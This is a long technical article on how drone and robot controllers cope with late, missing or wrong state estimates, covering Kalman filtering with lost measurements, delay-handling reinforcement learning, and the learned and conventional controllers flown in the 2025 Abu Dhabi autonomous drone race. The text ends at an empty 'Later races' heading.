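When a measurement doesn't arrive, a Kalman filter skips the correction and keeps predicting, and its covariance grows. The separation principle still holds for the LQG problem as long as the estimator can detect which measurements arrived.

Sinopoli, Schenato and colleagues (2004), in *Kalman Filtering with Intermittent Observations*, worked out how many measurements a filter can lose. Take a system with a single state, x⁺ = ax + w, where a is greater than 1 and each measurement arrives with probability λ. The average squared error stays bounded only if

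λ > 1 − 1/a²

Each missed measurement multiplies the error variance by roughly a², where a is the factor by which the error grows in one step without a measurement. If each measurement arrives independently with probability λ, the probability of missing j in a row is (1 − λ)^j. The average error variance is finite only if this probability shrinks faster than the variance grows, which requires a²(1 − λ) < 1. For a = 1.2, at least about 31 per cent of measurements have to arrive.

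The result assumes a linear system, Gaussian noise of known covariance, and losses that are independent of each other. The formula is also exact for larger systems with only one unstable mode, or with sensors from which the whole state can be calculated directly. For other systems, setting *a* to the largest eigenvalue gives only a lower limit on the critical probability.

The critical probability depends on how often the camera takes images. For a 0.5 m pendulum, it is 26 per cent at 30 images a second and 9 per cent at 90. Both amount to about eight images a second.

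Censi (2009), in *Geometric remarks on Kalman filtering with intermittent observations*, argues that crossing this threshold need not cause a dramatic change. The average absolute error stays bounded as long as λ exceeds 1 − 1/a, which is about 17 per cent for a = 1.2. If 25 per cent of measurements arrive, the average absolute error is therefore finite but the average squared error is infinite, because very long gaps are rare but produce extremely large errors.

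For a vehicle near a wall, the length of individual gaps matters more than either average. Even if half of all measurements arrive, a camera taking 30 images a second loses ten or more in a row about once a minute. With a = 1.2, the error grows sixfold over ten missed images.

Real losses also tend to come in bursts. On the Delft drone, interference corrupted images mostly during hard acceleration. *Kalman Filtering with Intermittent Observations* (Mo and Sinopoli, 2012) analyses such bursts. In the single-state case, whether the average squared error stays bounded depends on a and the probability that one loss follows another. If that probability is 75 per cent and a = 1.2, then a² × 0.75 = 1.08, which is above 1, so the error is unbounded even if 90 per cent of all images arrive.

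When a drone has no usable camera images, its IMU-based position error grows as a power of time instead of exponentially, so in this theory the critical probability is zero. The drone may still hit something before the next good image. The Delft drone completed its two laps with half its images corrupted. On a flight with 75 per cent of them corrupted, it flew more than 25 m without a valid image, passed through one gate and crashed into the next.

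### Timestamp, correct, replay

If the estimator knows how old a measurement is, it can remove most of the error caused by the delay:

1. The computer keeps a short history of IMU readings and state estimates, each with its time.
2. When an image arrives, the estimator uses its timestamp and the calibrated delays to work out when the camera took it.
3. The estimator goes back to its estimate for that moment and corrects it with the image.
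4. It then replays the IMU readings from that moment to the present, which brings the corrected estimate up to date.

The Delft drone has to replay about 17 accelerometer readings for an image that is 17 ms old. An accelerometer bias of 0.02 m/s² adds only 3 micrometres of position error over those 17 ms. Without this procedure, a perfectly accurate image taken at 28 m/s would seem to put the drone 0.48 m behind its predicted position, and a filter with a gain of 0.5 would move the estimate back by 0.24 m. In Bahnam and colleagues' simulations, the procedure reduced the position error by almost two-thirds.

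Replay can't account for anything the IMU doesn't measure, such as an obstacle that has moved since the camera took the image. It also doesn't compensate for slow motors. A controller can compensate for actuation delay by predicting the state at the moment its command will take effect and responding to that prediction, or a designer can include the delay in training. Prediction requires a value for the delay. *Robustness of Nonlinear Predictor Feedback Laws to Time- and State-Dependent Delay Perturbations* (2012) studies predictors that use a constant value while the true delay varies. Its stability guarantee holds only if the variation and the starting state are within limits.

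### A wrong timestamp: Ingenuity's sixth flight

A wrong timestamp can do more harm than a long delay of known length. If the delay is known, replaying the IMU data leaves only the IMU's drift over a fraction of a second. A wrong timestamp makes the estimator compare the image with its estimate for the wrong moment, so the vehicle's motion between the two moments looks like an estimation error. The estimator corrects for this false error, and its covariance doesn't grow to reflect the problem. The controller then moves the vehicle in response to the changed estimate, which produces new false errors in the next images.

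On its sixth flight, on 22 May 2021, the Ingenuity helicopter was due to climb to 10 m, fly 150 m southwest at 4 m/s and then fly two shorter legs, according to NASA. About 54 seconds into the flight, a glitch lost one image and mistimed all the later ones. The helicopter then repeatedly sped up and slowed down and rocked by more than 20°, with large control inputs and spikes in power consumption. The oscillation continued until the final descent, but Ingenuity landed within about 5 m of its target.

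Losing one image would hardly have mattered by itself. At 30 images a second, Ingenuity's software had to rely on the IMU for only an extra 33 ms, which it could do easily. But if the glitch shifted every later timestamp by the same 33 ms, each image taken at 4 m/s would have produced a false position error of about 13 cm. As the helicopter began to rock, its rotation would have added more false errors.

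Håvard Grip, Ingenuity's chief pilot, credits the safe landing partly to a generous stability margin, including a margin for timing errors, that earlier flights had never fully needed. Engineers could design for this margin because Ingenuity used a conventional control law. With a learned policy, they would probably have to measure the margin, for example by increasing the measurement delay in simulation until the policy fails.

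The other decision was to ignore the camera in the last phase of every descent to keep the motion estimates smooth. Once the software stopped using the mistimed images, Ingenuity stopped oscillating, levelled out and touched down at its intended speed. Ignoring the camera is safe only briefly, because the accelerometer bias in the earlier drift table adds 25 cm of position error in five seconds.

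## How can a policy be trained to tolerate wrong or late estimates?

Reinforcement learning adjusts a policy by trial and error to raise the total reward it earns over many simulated runs, called episodes. This procedure does not require the policy to have a stability margin. In 2018, Venkataraman and Seiler trained a policy on Doyle's example, the LQG problem whose best controller tolerates almost no modelling error (*Recovering Robustness in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*).

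Venkataraman and Seiler trained a policy that had four adjustable numbers and received only the noisy measurement. The search began from 30,000 random settings and improved each one in small steps. The best policy performed 8 per cent worse than the optimal LQG controller and was nearly as fragile. In their version of the example, with a command every 0.1 seconds, the LQG loop becomes unstable if the effect of the command rises by 0.07 per cent, and the loop with the trained policy becomes unstable if it rises by 1.1 per cent. They calculated the expected rewards exactly instead of estimating them from runs, so unlucky sampling can't explain the result.

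Their remedy is to multiply the command by 1 + δ during training, drawing a new random δ between −b and b each time they collect data. A policy that becomes unstable at δ = 0.05 then earns very poor rewards in some runs. As b rose from 0 to 0.4, both the margin and the cost grew.

Increasing the disturbance during training doesn't have the same effect, and in this example it makes the margin smaller. An error in the command's effect is inside the control loop and grows with the command, unlike a disturbance, which pushes the vehicle from outside. The classical remedy for Doyle's example adds fictitious noise only where the command enters, whereas the example's own disturbance pushes both states equally. Randomising the wrong thing can therefore make a policy more fragile.

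### Randomised errors in simulation

Training with random variations in the simulator is called domain randomisation, and it can cover errors in the estimate too. Alves Neto gives the general objective, which is to find the policy parameters θ that maximise

E_φ [ E [ total reward of π_θ under φ ] ]

Here φ holds the settings of one episode, such as the size of a bias, the length of a delay or the probability of losing an image. The inner average is over runs with those settings, and the outer average is over the range of settings the designer chose.

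The easiest error to add in training is white noise, an independent random error in every estimate. It is also the least useful, because the vehicle's inertia averages most of it out. Suppose a drone holds a centre line by commanding, 100 times a second, a sideways speed in metres per second equal to twice its estimated distance from the line in metres. White noise with a standard deviation of 10 cm moves the drone by only about 1 cm, whereas a constant bias of 10 cm moves it by the full 10 cm. Training with this white noise therefore exposes the policy to only about a tenth of the displacement that the bias would cause.

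Simulated errors therefore have to persist within an episode, as real ones do:

- For a bias, the simulator draws one offset at the start and adds it to every estimate.
- For drift, it adds a small random step to the error each time and never removes it. At 100 steps a second, steps of 1.3 cm add up to about 1 m after a minute.
- For dropouts, it makes one lost image raise the chance of losing the next. If images are lost independently half the time, the average gap is two images. If a lost image and a good one are each followed by another of the same kind 90 per cent of the time, the camera still loses half its images, but the average gap is ten.

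What a policy can learn from this training depends on whether anything on board reveals the error. A drone with only a camera and an IMU cannot detect a bias in its global position estimate, so training can at best teach the policy to leave more room beside a mapped wall. If two sensors disagree, a policy with memory can infer which one to rely on.

Domain randomisation needs no change to the network or the training algorithm, which explains much of its popularity. Alves Neto rates it low on sample efficiency, because the policy must train under many conditions, and notes that it offers no safety guarantee. Another weakness is that training optimises average reward. If one episode in 100 has a large bias, a policy that crashes in all of them loses only about 1 per cent of its average reward.

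### Training against an opponent

Adversarial training replaces the random errors with deliberately chosen ones. The usual framework is the state-adversarial Markov decision process, which Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2020. In the notation of *Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness* (2025), each time step goes as follows:

1. The vehicle is in its true state s.
2. An opponent replaces s with some ŝ from the set B(s), which contains every state within a distance ε of s.
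3. The policy chooses a command a using ŝ.
4. The vehicle moves to a new state that depends on s and a. The opponent has changed the estimate but not the vehicle.

The robustness gap is the reward the policy expects without an opponent minus the reward it expects against the most damaging one.

Zhang and colleagues proved that the loss is small if the policy's output changes little within B(s), as expected from the slope limits discussed earlier. Penalising such changes in training helps, but policies trained that way remained vulnerable to opponents that plan several steps ahead. A later method alternates between training the policy and training the opponent, both by reinforcement learning, which roughly doubles the number of simulated steps.

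Nakanishi, Kubo and colleagues (2025), in *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness*, avoid that expense. Many reinforcement learning algorithms already train a second network, the critic, to estimate the future reward of taking a given action in a given state. The critic can therefore also estimate V(s, ŝ), the future reward if the vehicle is in s and the policy acts on ŝ. In one of their two methods, the opponent picks ŝ with a probability proportional to

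p(ŝ | s) exp(−V(s, ŝ)/α)

where p is uniform over B(s). When α is very large, the opponent's choice is plain random noise. As α shrinks, the choice approaches the worst case.

The table compares this method with soft actor-critic (SAC), the standard algorithm it builds on, in four simulated walking and running tasks. Each cell gives the average score with no error, with random errors, and under the most damaging attack the researchers tried.

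| Task | SAC: none / random / worst | Trained against an opponent: none / random / worst |
| --- | --- | --- |
| HalfCheetah | 10,985 / 6,411 / −51 | 5,881 / 5,798 / 3,584 |
| Walker2d | 5,866 / 5,601 / 337 | 5,604 / 5,609 / 4,981 |
| Ant | 6,583 / 996 / −1,953 | 6,719 / 6,552 / 2,757 |
| Hopper | 3,199 / 3,213 / 2,979 | 3,228 / 3,230 / 2,986 |

On HalfCheetah, adversarial training lowers the ordinary score by 46 per cent, and the resulting policy still does slightly worse than SAC under random errors. It helps there only if errors are considerably worse than random. On Ant, it doesn't lower the ordinary score and helps a great deal, even against random errors. The Hopper policy was already robust without adversarial training.

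Worst-case training can reduce ordinary performance because the policy gets no credit for a manoeuvre that works only when the estimate is good. Nakanishi and colleagues compare the choice to crossing a valley in fog, where a long, wide bridge is safer than a short, narrow one. In clear weather, the longer route is unnecessary. Training against an opponent that alters observations can also stop a policy from learning if the opponent is too strong. On Ant, training failed when the opponent altered every observation, and an even mix of altered and true observations worked better.

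B(s) is also an awkward description of the error for a vehicle without satellite navigation. A single ε allows equal errors in every quantity, even though tilt estimates are usually good and position estimates are usually poor. Position drift also eventually exceeds any fixed ε.

### What a certificate covers

The worst score in the table comes from the attacks the researchers tried, and a stronger attack might do more damage. A certificate is a proven lower limit on the reward that holds under every allowed error. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (Li, Panda and Xiang, 2026) computes such limits for smoothed policies, which add Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to each estimate before acting on it. The noise partly masks any error the opponent adds.

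The mathematics is simple in the case of a yes-or-no outcome such as landing safely. Let δₜ be the opponent's error at step t, and suppose that √(Σ|δₜ|²) over the whole episode is at most ε. The probability of a safe landing then falls by at most

2Φ(ε/2σ) − 1

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With σ = 5 cm, a single error of 1 cm lowers the probability by at most 8 percentage points.

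Persistent errors use up this budget quickly. At the Delft drone's 500 commands a second, a constant bias of 1 cm has a total size of √500 × 1 cm, or 22 cm, over one second of flight. The possible loss is then 97 percentage points, so the certificate guarantees almost nothing. A 1 cm bias would hardly affect most flights, but the certificate has to cover the most harmful sequence of errors with the same total size.

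Li and colleagues also raised the guaranteed reward by training policies to maximise approximately the average reward plus (β/2) times its variance. They made β negative, so unpredictable results count against a policy. On Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft landing, the guaranteed reward improved as β went from −0.3 to −0.7 and fell at −0.8. A simpler machine-maintenance problem suggests why. Cautious policies repair the machine earlier, so a misreading of its wear is less likely to change the decision, but overly cautious policies repair it far too often.

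Li and colleagues estimate these limits from simulated runs, so the limits hold with 99 per cent confidence rather than with certainty. They apply to the simulator's dynamics and to the smoothed policy, whose added noise may reduce performance. Li and colleagues also review certificates for single decisions, which give the largest error that leaves the chosen action unchanged but don't show that the action was good.

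### Memory

A policy that uses only the latest estimate can't distinguish a bias from a real displacement. A recurrent policy can, because it carries a summary of the past, h, from one step to the next:

hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, oₜ, aₜ₋₁)

Here oₜ is the new observation and aₜ₋₁ is the previous command. The policy chooses its next command from the summary hₜ. A Kalman filter has the same form, with the estimate and covariance as its summary. In a recurrent policy, training determines what the summary contains and how it changes.

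Suppose a walking robot's terrain map is wrong by the same height everywhere, with a standard deviation of 10 cm, and each footfall measures the true height to within 2 cm. After four footfalls, comparing the map with the measured heights reduces the uncertainty in the map's offset to about 1 cm. If the map's errors were instead independent from place to place, past footfalls would not help estimate the error at the next one. Training a recurrent policy only on independent errors therefore does not reward learning this comparison, so the policy needs both memory and training errors that persist across footfalls.

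In work from 2022, engineers at ETH Zurich trained the four-legged robot ANYmal to tolerate errors in its terrain map. A teacher policy first learned to walk in simulation with the true terrain heights. A recurrent student then learned to copy the teacher's commands from joint readings and terrain heights corrupted with simulated noise and offsets. The student's memory, called a belief encoder, also had to reconstruct the true heights, so the student learned state estimation and walking together. A learned gate controls how much of the terrain data reaches the policy. In deep snow or tall grass, where the map shows a surface that won't bear weight, the robot relies mainly on what it senses through its legs.

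Training a recurrent policy requires processing whole sequences in order, which takes more memory and computing time. Alves Neto adds that learning becomes harder when a reward depends on something that happened much earlier, and that results can be sensitive to where the training algorithm cuts the sequences. The cuts matter for drift because a two-second training sequence contains little evidence of an error that takes a minute to build up.

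### Acting on an old state

Delay has an exact solution in principle. If observations arrive Δ steps late, the policy can receive the last observed state together with every command issued since:

xₜ = (sₜ₋Δ, aₜ₋Δ, …, aₜ₋₁)

The augmented state contains everything known about the present, so standard reinforcement learning applies again. The best policy for the augmented problem is also the best for the delayed one.

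Plain augmentation becomes difficult with longer delays because the number of augmented states grows exponentially. With four possible actions and a delay of five steps, each observed state has 4⁵ = 1,024 possible command histories. With a delay of 20 steps, it has about a trillion. The policy would have to learn what to do for each combination of state and history separately, except where the network generalises across them.

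Most of these distinctions don't matter. If a robot on an open grid moves one cell north, south, east or west at each step, the 1,024 histories lead to only 36 cells. *Delayed Homomorphic Reinforcement Learning for Environments with Delayed Feedback* (Lee, Kim and Han, 2026) merges augmented states that imply the same belief (the probabilities for the current state). When the dynamics are deterministic, the merged problem has no more states than the problem without delay, and its best policy is also optimal for the delayed problem.

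The practical method trains a policy without searching for the groups. Once the late observations have arrived, it pairs each state with the command that followed it, which gives a record like one from an undelayed system. It trains an ordinary policy on that record, then uses that policy to guide a second one that receives the augmented state.

The table gives HalfCheetah scores averaged over all of training, so they reflect learning speed as well as the final result. One step is 0.05 seconds. Without delay, the average score is 8,608.

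| Method | 5 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ignore the delay | −276 | −281 | −262 |
| Predict the present one step at a time | 1,753 | 555 | 553 |
| Plain augmentation | 2,131 | 946 | 111 |
| Augmented policy, critic using the original state | 5,216 | 4,267 | 2,861 |
| Lee, Kim and Han's method | 5,226 | 4,551 | 4,089 |

A policy that ignores a quarter-second delay does no better than random commands. Step-by-step prediction accumulates errors because each predicted state is the input for the next prediction. The critic in the fourth row can use the original state because it is used only during training, when the late observations have already arrived.

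Merging is exact only for deterministic dynamics. Lee, Kim and Han tested their method with a delay of 10 steps and random errors of 10 per cent added to the commands. It kept 65 to 84 per cent of its noise-free score, depending on the task, while the method in the fourth row kept 69 to 89 per cent.

A flying vehicle that replays its IMU readings also accounts for gusts, which do not appear in its past commands. Learned delay methods are therefore most useful for what replay misses, such as moving obstacles and slow motors.

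### Delays of unknown length

Lee, Kim and Han's method also requires a fixed delay. When delays vary, observations can arrive in the wrong order, or several at once. In *Reinforcement Learning via Conservative Agent for Environments with Random Delays*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) make the delay constant by having the agent hold each observation until its age equals the maximum possible delay. Any method for constant delays can then be used.

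With random delays of up to 20 steps on HalfCheetah, this agent scored 3,727, against 861 for an earlier method designed for random delays. Averaged over six tasks, the agent kept 91 per cent of the delay-free performance with a maximum delay of 5 steps and 81 per cent with 10. However, it never benefits from a fresh observation. If images are usually 17 ms old but occasionally 100 ms, the agent always acts on images 100 ms old. It also requires that the delay never exceed the assumed maximum.

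*Model-Based Reinforcement Learning under Random Observation Delays* (Karamzade, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that uses each observation as soon as it arrives. The agent has a world model, a network that predicts how the state will change after each command. When a late observation arrives, the agent goes back to the last moment before any gap in its observations and works forward again. It corrects the predicted state with each observation it has and relies on the model where observations are missing. This is the timestamp-and-replay procedure with a learned model in place of the IMU.

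The tests used simulated robot-arm tasks with camera images and a limit of 50 steps. With delays of about 20 steps, the world-model agent reached its target in every run, while a simpler agent that treated the latest available image as current reached it in 25 per cent. The world-model agent pressed a button in 91 per cent of runs, compared with 12 per cent for the simpler agent. With delays of at most 5 steps, the world model helped little, and the simpler agent pressed the button in 99 per cent of runs, compared with 90 per cent for the world-model agent. A third agent, which paused until new images arrived, failed in nearly all the tests, even with short delays.

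On HalfCheetah with delays of up to 20 steps, the world model scored 2,959 and another method scored 4,243, so neither is best in every setting. The world model's computing time also grows with the maximum delay, because it may have to rework more steps each time.

### Large models that act while they compute

Some learned controllers are slow enough to be the main source of delay. A vision-language-action model is a large network that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot commands. It makes up for its slowness by outputting a chunk of commands at a time, often enough for about a second of movement.

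The inference delay is the number of control steps between taking an image and finishing the chunk computed from it. *Understanding Asynchronous Inference Methods for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Agouzoul, 2026) lists estimates for one widely used model. At 50 commands a second, an onboard Jetson Thor computer takes 53 ms, or two steps, and a remote server on a slow connection takes 273 ms, or 13 steps. Without an outside link, only the onboard computer can be used. For other models, *Xiaomi-Robotics-0* (2026) reports 80 ms on a powerful desktop graphics card, and a smaller model in Agouzoul's tests took about 400 ms on an older card.

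Unlike a robot arm, which can stop and wait for its next chunk of commands, a drone has to keep following the old chunk while it computes the new one. When the new chunk is ready, its first few commands are out of date, and the rest may not fit the motion in progress. *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies* (2025) notes that switching straight to the new chunk can cause a sudden, very high acceleration. Its method, real-time chunking, fixes the commands that the robot will carry out during the computation and generates the rest of the new chunk to continue smoothly from them.

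Smooth motion doesn't make the image more recent, though. Later methods deal with the delay in other ways. Agouzoul compared four of them on the same simulated arm tasks. The success rates are approximate.

| Method | No delay | 20 steps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Switch chunks without adjustment | 61% | 10–12% |
| Real-time chunking | 75% | 20% |
| The same idea built into training, with delays of up to 8 steps | 60% | 25% |
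| VLASH, trained with delays of up to 16 steps | 57–61% | 56% |
| A2C2 | 70% | 58% |

*VLASH* (2025) estimates where the robot will be by applying the commands already issued to its last known state, and the network plans from that estimate. Its score in the table is an upper limit, because the test supplied true future states instead of predicted ones. A2C2 leaves the large network unchanged and adds a small one that corrects every command using the latest observation. It led at delays of four steps or more, which suggests that a little fresh information helps more than careful planning from an old image. It also increased the computation per chunk by 75 per cent.

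*JEPA-Tuner* (2026) also reports that real-time chunking and its trained successors lose much of their performance at high delays. *FutureRTC* (2026) generates the observations and states expected at execution, and *Real-Time Robot Execution with Masked Action Chunking* (2026) trains corrections by hiding parts of the chunks. Unlike the fresh image A2C2 uses, a predicted image can't show an obstacle that appeared after the last real image.

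### Errors nobody simulated

The main objection to these training methods is that they cover only the errors the designer anticipated. Adversarial training partly answers this objection because the designer no longer has to guess the pattern of the errors. But the designer still has to choose the limit ε, and the policy will not have trained on errors outside it.

Tests on "unseen" errors can include errors the agent already met in training. Karamzade and colleagues trained their agent on delays of 0 to 20 steps, then tested it on different distributions, including one with longer delays. The agent still performed well, but those longer delays ran from 10 to 20 steps, all within the training range.

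Agouzoul tested delays beyond the training range, with mixed results. In fast two-dimensional physics tasks, chunking policies trained on delays of up to 4, 8 or 15 steps performed almost identically, even at delays not seen in training. On the arm tasks, policies of the same type got much worse at such delays. At 20 steps, the one trained on delays of up to 4 succeeded 33 per cent of the time and the one trained on up to 8 only 25 per cent. With VLASH, a wider range helped at long delays but lowered success by nearly 10 percentage points at short ones in the physics tasks, so designers can't simply randomise everything as widely as possible.

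The best evidence against the objection comes from methods with an explicit model of the problem. Karamzade and colleagues also trained their world model without delays and then ran it with delays of up to 10 steps. On HalfCheetah it scored 2,642, about half its score after training with delays, and on one of the six tasks it did better than the version trained with delays. An agent that estimates the current state from timestamps and a model of motion doesn't need to have been trained on every delay.

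It needs correct timestamps, and Karamzade and colleagues assume that every observation has one. The fault on Ingenuity's sixth flight broke that assumption. A designer who had simulated noise, bias, lost images and long delays could still have missed it. Designers can look for such gaps by leaving a whole type of fault out of training and then testing the policy on it. If a policy that was never trained on mistimed images still flies safely with them, there is some reason to trust it with faults nobody has thought of.

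## What happened when learned controllers flew on onboard estimates alone?

The Delft racing drone entered the April 2025 race in Abu Dhabi with a policy that assumes a perfect state estimate. The training simulator randomized the drone's physics but didn't accurately reproduce the errors of camera-based estimation. The policy had only the onboard estimate in flight, so the race tested how far a learned controller can get on estimates that it treats as exact.

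### The race

The organisers supplied the drones, each with a single camera and an IMU. The 100 by 30 m hall had no motion-capture system, and Bahnam and colleagues add that teams weren't allowed to measure the track precisely. Each drone had to fly two laps through 11 square gates. The course included a split-S, in which the drone flies through an upper gate, then dives through a lower one in the opposite direction.

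Delft's drone won both the solo time trial and a knockout tournament against human champions, although speed alone may not have decided the tournament. The organisers list times of 17.18 and 16.59 seconds for the drone in its first two heats, but no finishing time for either opponent. They list no time for the drone or the pilot in the final. The human pilots' times in the other heats range from about 19 to 24 seconds, so the drone was clearly faster when it finished.

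In a separate race with four autonomous drones, Delft came third. Its drone caught up with a slower one and flew into it, because nothing on board could detect other drones.

### Room for error

The policies' training left room for estimation errors, although it didn't include realistic ones. The real gates were 1.5 m wide on the inside and the drone is about 0.3 m wide, so its centre could pass up to 60 cm from the centre of the gate. The simulated openings were much smaller, so the fastest policy had to pass within 28 cm of the centre of most gates and the slowest within 20 cm. If they flew as accurately in the hall, the fastest policy had about 32 cm left for estimation errors and the slowest had about 40 cm.

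Delay alone could have used up most of that. In the simulations with a 17 ms image delay, the typical (root-mean-square) position error was 0.289 m without the timestamp-and-replay procedure and 0.103 m with it.

To train the policy to point the camera where it was flying, the team added a penalty whenever the next gate was more than 60° from the camera's axis. Bahnam and colleagues regard the need for such hand-designed rewards as a drawback of training the controller separately from the vision system.

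Even so, the camera images often contained too few gate corners to calculate a position. On the fastest successful flight, 963 of 1,620 images contained enough, and the filter relied on prediction for the other two-fifths. The filter also gave more weight to positions that were likely to be more precise. At a distance of 5 m, it assumed a standard deviation of 18 cm for a position based on four corners of one gate, and 6 cm for one based on eight corners of two gates.

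The camera's mount caused a further problem. It was made of flexible plastic, so a crash or a repair could change the camera's angle, and an error of 2° shifts a gate 5 m away by 17 cm. With motion capture, the team could have measured the resulting position error directly. Instead it used the gates themselves:

1. After a crash or repair, the drone flew the course with one of the slower policies.
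2. For each recorded image, software drew the gates where the state estimate implied they should appear.
3. It compared them with the gates that the neural network had found in the image.
4. It adjusted the assumed camera angles and repeated the comparison, about 40 times, to find the angles with the best overlap.

In ten simulated flights with starting errors of up to 2° on each axis, adjusting the angles reduced the average error to 0.14° in pitch, 0.49° in roll and 0.71° in yaw. The method needs a map of the gates, and if the map is wrong, some of its error will probably end up in the adjusted angles.

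### Hard manoeuvres that spoiled the estimate

The drone's two worst sensor faults came from the way the policy flew. Its commands produced up to 7 g of thrust, which helped to saturate the accelerometers and make the filter's estimate diverge, mostly during the split-S and in a fast turn early in the second lap. The saturated accelerometers often gave erratic readings instead of staying at their 16 g limit, which would have been easy to recognise.

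The remedy was to calculate the acceleration from a model of the drone. When the model and the accelerometers differed by more than 22 m/s², the filter used the model's value. It also increased its covariance for position and attitude, which gave the next camera measurements more weight.

The high threshold is probably necessary. On the fastest lap, the measured forces sometimes differed from the model by more than 30 per cent, which at 7 g is about 21 m/s². A much lower threshold would sometimes have replaced good readings with worse values.

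The policy that won the time trial finished two of four flights without the correction and all three with it. With so few flights, both crashes would have fallen among the four uncorrected ones 29 per cent of the time even if the correction had made no difference. Replayed flight data give better evidence. In one crash, the original filter's estimate departed from the drone's real path, while the corrected filter, run on the same recording, tracked the drone's descent into the gate it hit.

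The other fault, camera interference, also got worse during hard acceleration. Thrust bent the long camera cables, which sometimes touched other electronics, including a storage drive that produced a lot of electrical noise.

Three checks together let the drone survive most of the interference, including the flight with half its images corrupted. The gate-finding network found no gates in the corrupted parts of an image, a geometric test discarded corners that didn't fit the expected shape, and the filter rejected positions too far from its prediction.

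Two of the ten recorded flights ended in crashes. In one, the camera failed completely. In the other, 75 per cent of the images were corrupted, and the drone flew more than 25 m without a valid one. Flying 25 m at 20 m/s takes 1.25 seconds. In that time, a velocity error of 0.5 m/s would produce a position error of about 0.6 m, which is the whole clearance.

The separation principle requires that commands don't affect the quality of the measurements, but on this drone they did. An aggressive command could saturate the accelerometers and cause interference that corrupted the other sensor's data, just when an accurate estimate mattered most. The policy could not learn this because its simulator included neither fault. Replacing the cables later solved the interference, but new wiring could not have stopped the accelerometers from saturating.

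### Crashes the simulator did not predict

Bahnam and colleagues trained a range of policies, from fast and risky to slow and safe, and flew each one 100 times in simulation with every physical parameter varied by up to 30 per cent. Each policy finished about 90 per cent of its flights. Simulated finishing times were close to the real ones, but simulated crash rates were much less accurate. They attribute this mainly to the simulator not properly modelling errors in the vision-based estimate, which caused some of the real crashes.

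The time-trial winner finished five of its seven real flights, and accelerometer saturation caused both crashes. The slowest policy finished 38 of 43, or 88 per cent. That is close to its rate in simulation, but partly by coincidence, because most of its failures came from hardware and development problems that the simulator didn't include either.

The policies coped well with what the simulator had varied. On the fastest lap, forces, torques and motor speeds sometimes went outside the 30 per cent range, and the drone still flew stably to the end. Randomised training had prepared the policy for a drone that was heavier or weaker than expected, but not for wrong state estimates.

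### The same drone with a conventional controller

A team from KAIST, a South Korean university, took third place in the time trial with a system that had learned perception but no learned controller. The system, described in *Drift-Corrected Monocular VIO and Perception-Aware Planning for Autonomous Drone Racing* (Azhari, Han and colleagues, 2025), used a neural network to find the corners of the gates. A conventional model predictive controller then repeatedly calculated the best commands for following a path planned before the race.

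The estimator started with ordinary visual-inertial odometry, which drifts. Each time the camera detected a gate, the system calculated the drone's position from it and compared that with the odometry's position. A separate Kalman filter estimated only the drift by smoothing these differences, and added the estimate to the odometry's position. Velocity and attitude came from the odometry without correction.

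Over eight flights on three tracks, the correction reduced the average position error from 1.04 m to 0.56 m. On the three flights over the competition track, the error fell from 1.25 m to 0.53 m. These figures depend on a reference path that the team reconstructed afterwards from the drone's own images and IMU data. The team checked this path by eye against the known gate positions, so an error that affected both the flight estimate and the reconstruction could have gone unnoticed.

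An average error of 0.53 m is nearly as large as the 0.6 m of clearance. The drone could still get through the gates because the error varies along the course and tends to shrink when a gate comes into view. Azhari and colleagues therefore planned a path that turned the camera early towards the next gate. This made a gate visible along 80 per cent of the path, up from 71 per cent.

The learned gate detector was unreliable at first in the competition hall, partly because the hall looked different from the places where the team had collected its training images. A short camera exposure helped the odometry by reducing motion blur, but it made the detector worse by darkening the images. The team fixed the problem by adding images from the hall to the training data, which a vehicle alone in an unfamiliar place can't do.

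The KAIST drone completed its two laps in 36.8 seconds, with a top speed of 12 m/s and an average distance of 0.35 m from the planned path. When the team raised the speed, the drone reached 13.5 m/s and the average distance grew to 0.46 m. It finished the first lap a second faster, then crashed in a sharp turn at the 12th gate. Azhari and colleagues don't say whether the estimate or the controller caused the crash.

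Delft's much faster time may not be due only to its learned controller, because the two teams also used different estimators, and Delft processed 90 images a second while KAIST processed 30. Both teams' controllers treated the estimate as exact, so this assumption isn't unique to neural networks. Azhari and colleagues point out that their drone couldn't plan a new path after a large estimation error. The Delft policy has no fixed path and computes each command from the latest estimate.

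In the drag race, the gates on the straight course were so far apart that the KAIST team's drone had to fly most of the way on odometry alone. The team chose a top speed of 16.5 m/s so that drift would have less time to grow before the next gate came into view, and the drone came second. Flying fast limits drift if the drift grows mainly with time and the odometry can handle the speed. An error that grows with distance, such as the sideways error from a wrong heading, would be just as large at any speed.

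### Training on measured errors or on images

Swift, the first autonomous drone to beat champion pilots, used a learned controller prepared for estimation errors. Swift combined stereo odometry with a gate-detecting network and a policy that commanded thrust and rotation rates. In 2022 it won several heats on an indoor track at speeds of up to about 22 m/s. Its designers published the results in *Nature* in 2023.

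Swift's designers used motion capture to measure how its estimates differed from the true state. They fitted a statistical model to the differences and used it in training, so the policy received estimates with realistic errors in simulation. The Delft team could not have collected such data in Abu Dhabi, where the rules banned external positioning.

A model of this kind is also specific to the conditions in which the designers measured the errors. A new hall, a different camera or a faster policy can change those errors. *On Your Own* (2025) reports performance at the level of professional pilots without any true-state data for tuning the estimator or controller. That system had a stereo camera, which can measure the distance to nearby objects directly because its two lenses are a known distance apart.

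A policy that maps images to commands does not need a state estimate to train on. If its simulator renders images, the policy learns to act on camera images and can also learn to keep useful things in view without a separate penalty. Bahnam and colleagues suggest that end-to-end learning might avoid their own controller's reliance on a perfect estimate.

| System | Main input to the controller | Output | Top speed |
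| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Swift | State estimate | Thrust and rotation rates | 22 m/s |
| Delft, 2025 | State estimate | Motor commands | 28 m/s |
| KAIST, 2025 | State estimate and planned path | Thrust and rotation rates | 12 m/s on the full course, 16 m/s on the straight |
| SkyDreamer | Pixels | Motor commands | 21 m/s |

The speeds come from different tracks, so they can only be compared roughly. Bahnam and colleagues think image-based policies haven't yet matched the best systems with a separate estimator.

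SkyDreamer doesn't use an accelerometer, so the saturation that brought down the Delft drone couldn't affect it, but camera interference might affect it more. The corrupted images from Abu Dhabi had purple bars, shifted sections and rows left over from earlier images. The Delft drone could discard such an image and continue on its IMU, whereas an image-based policy would have to learn to do the equivalent from examples in training.

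### Later races

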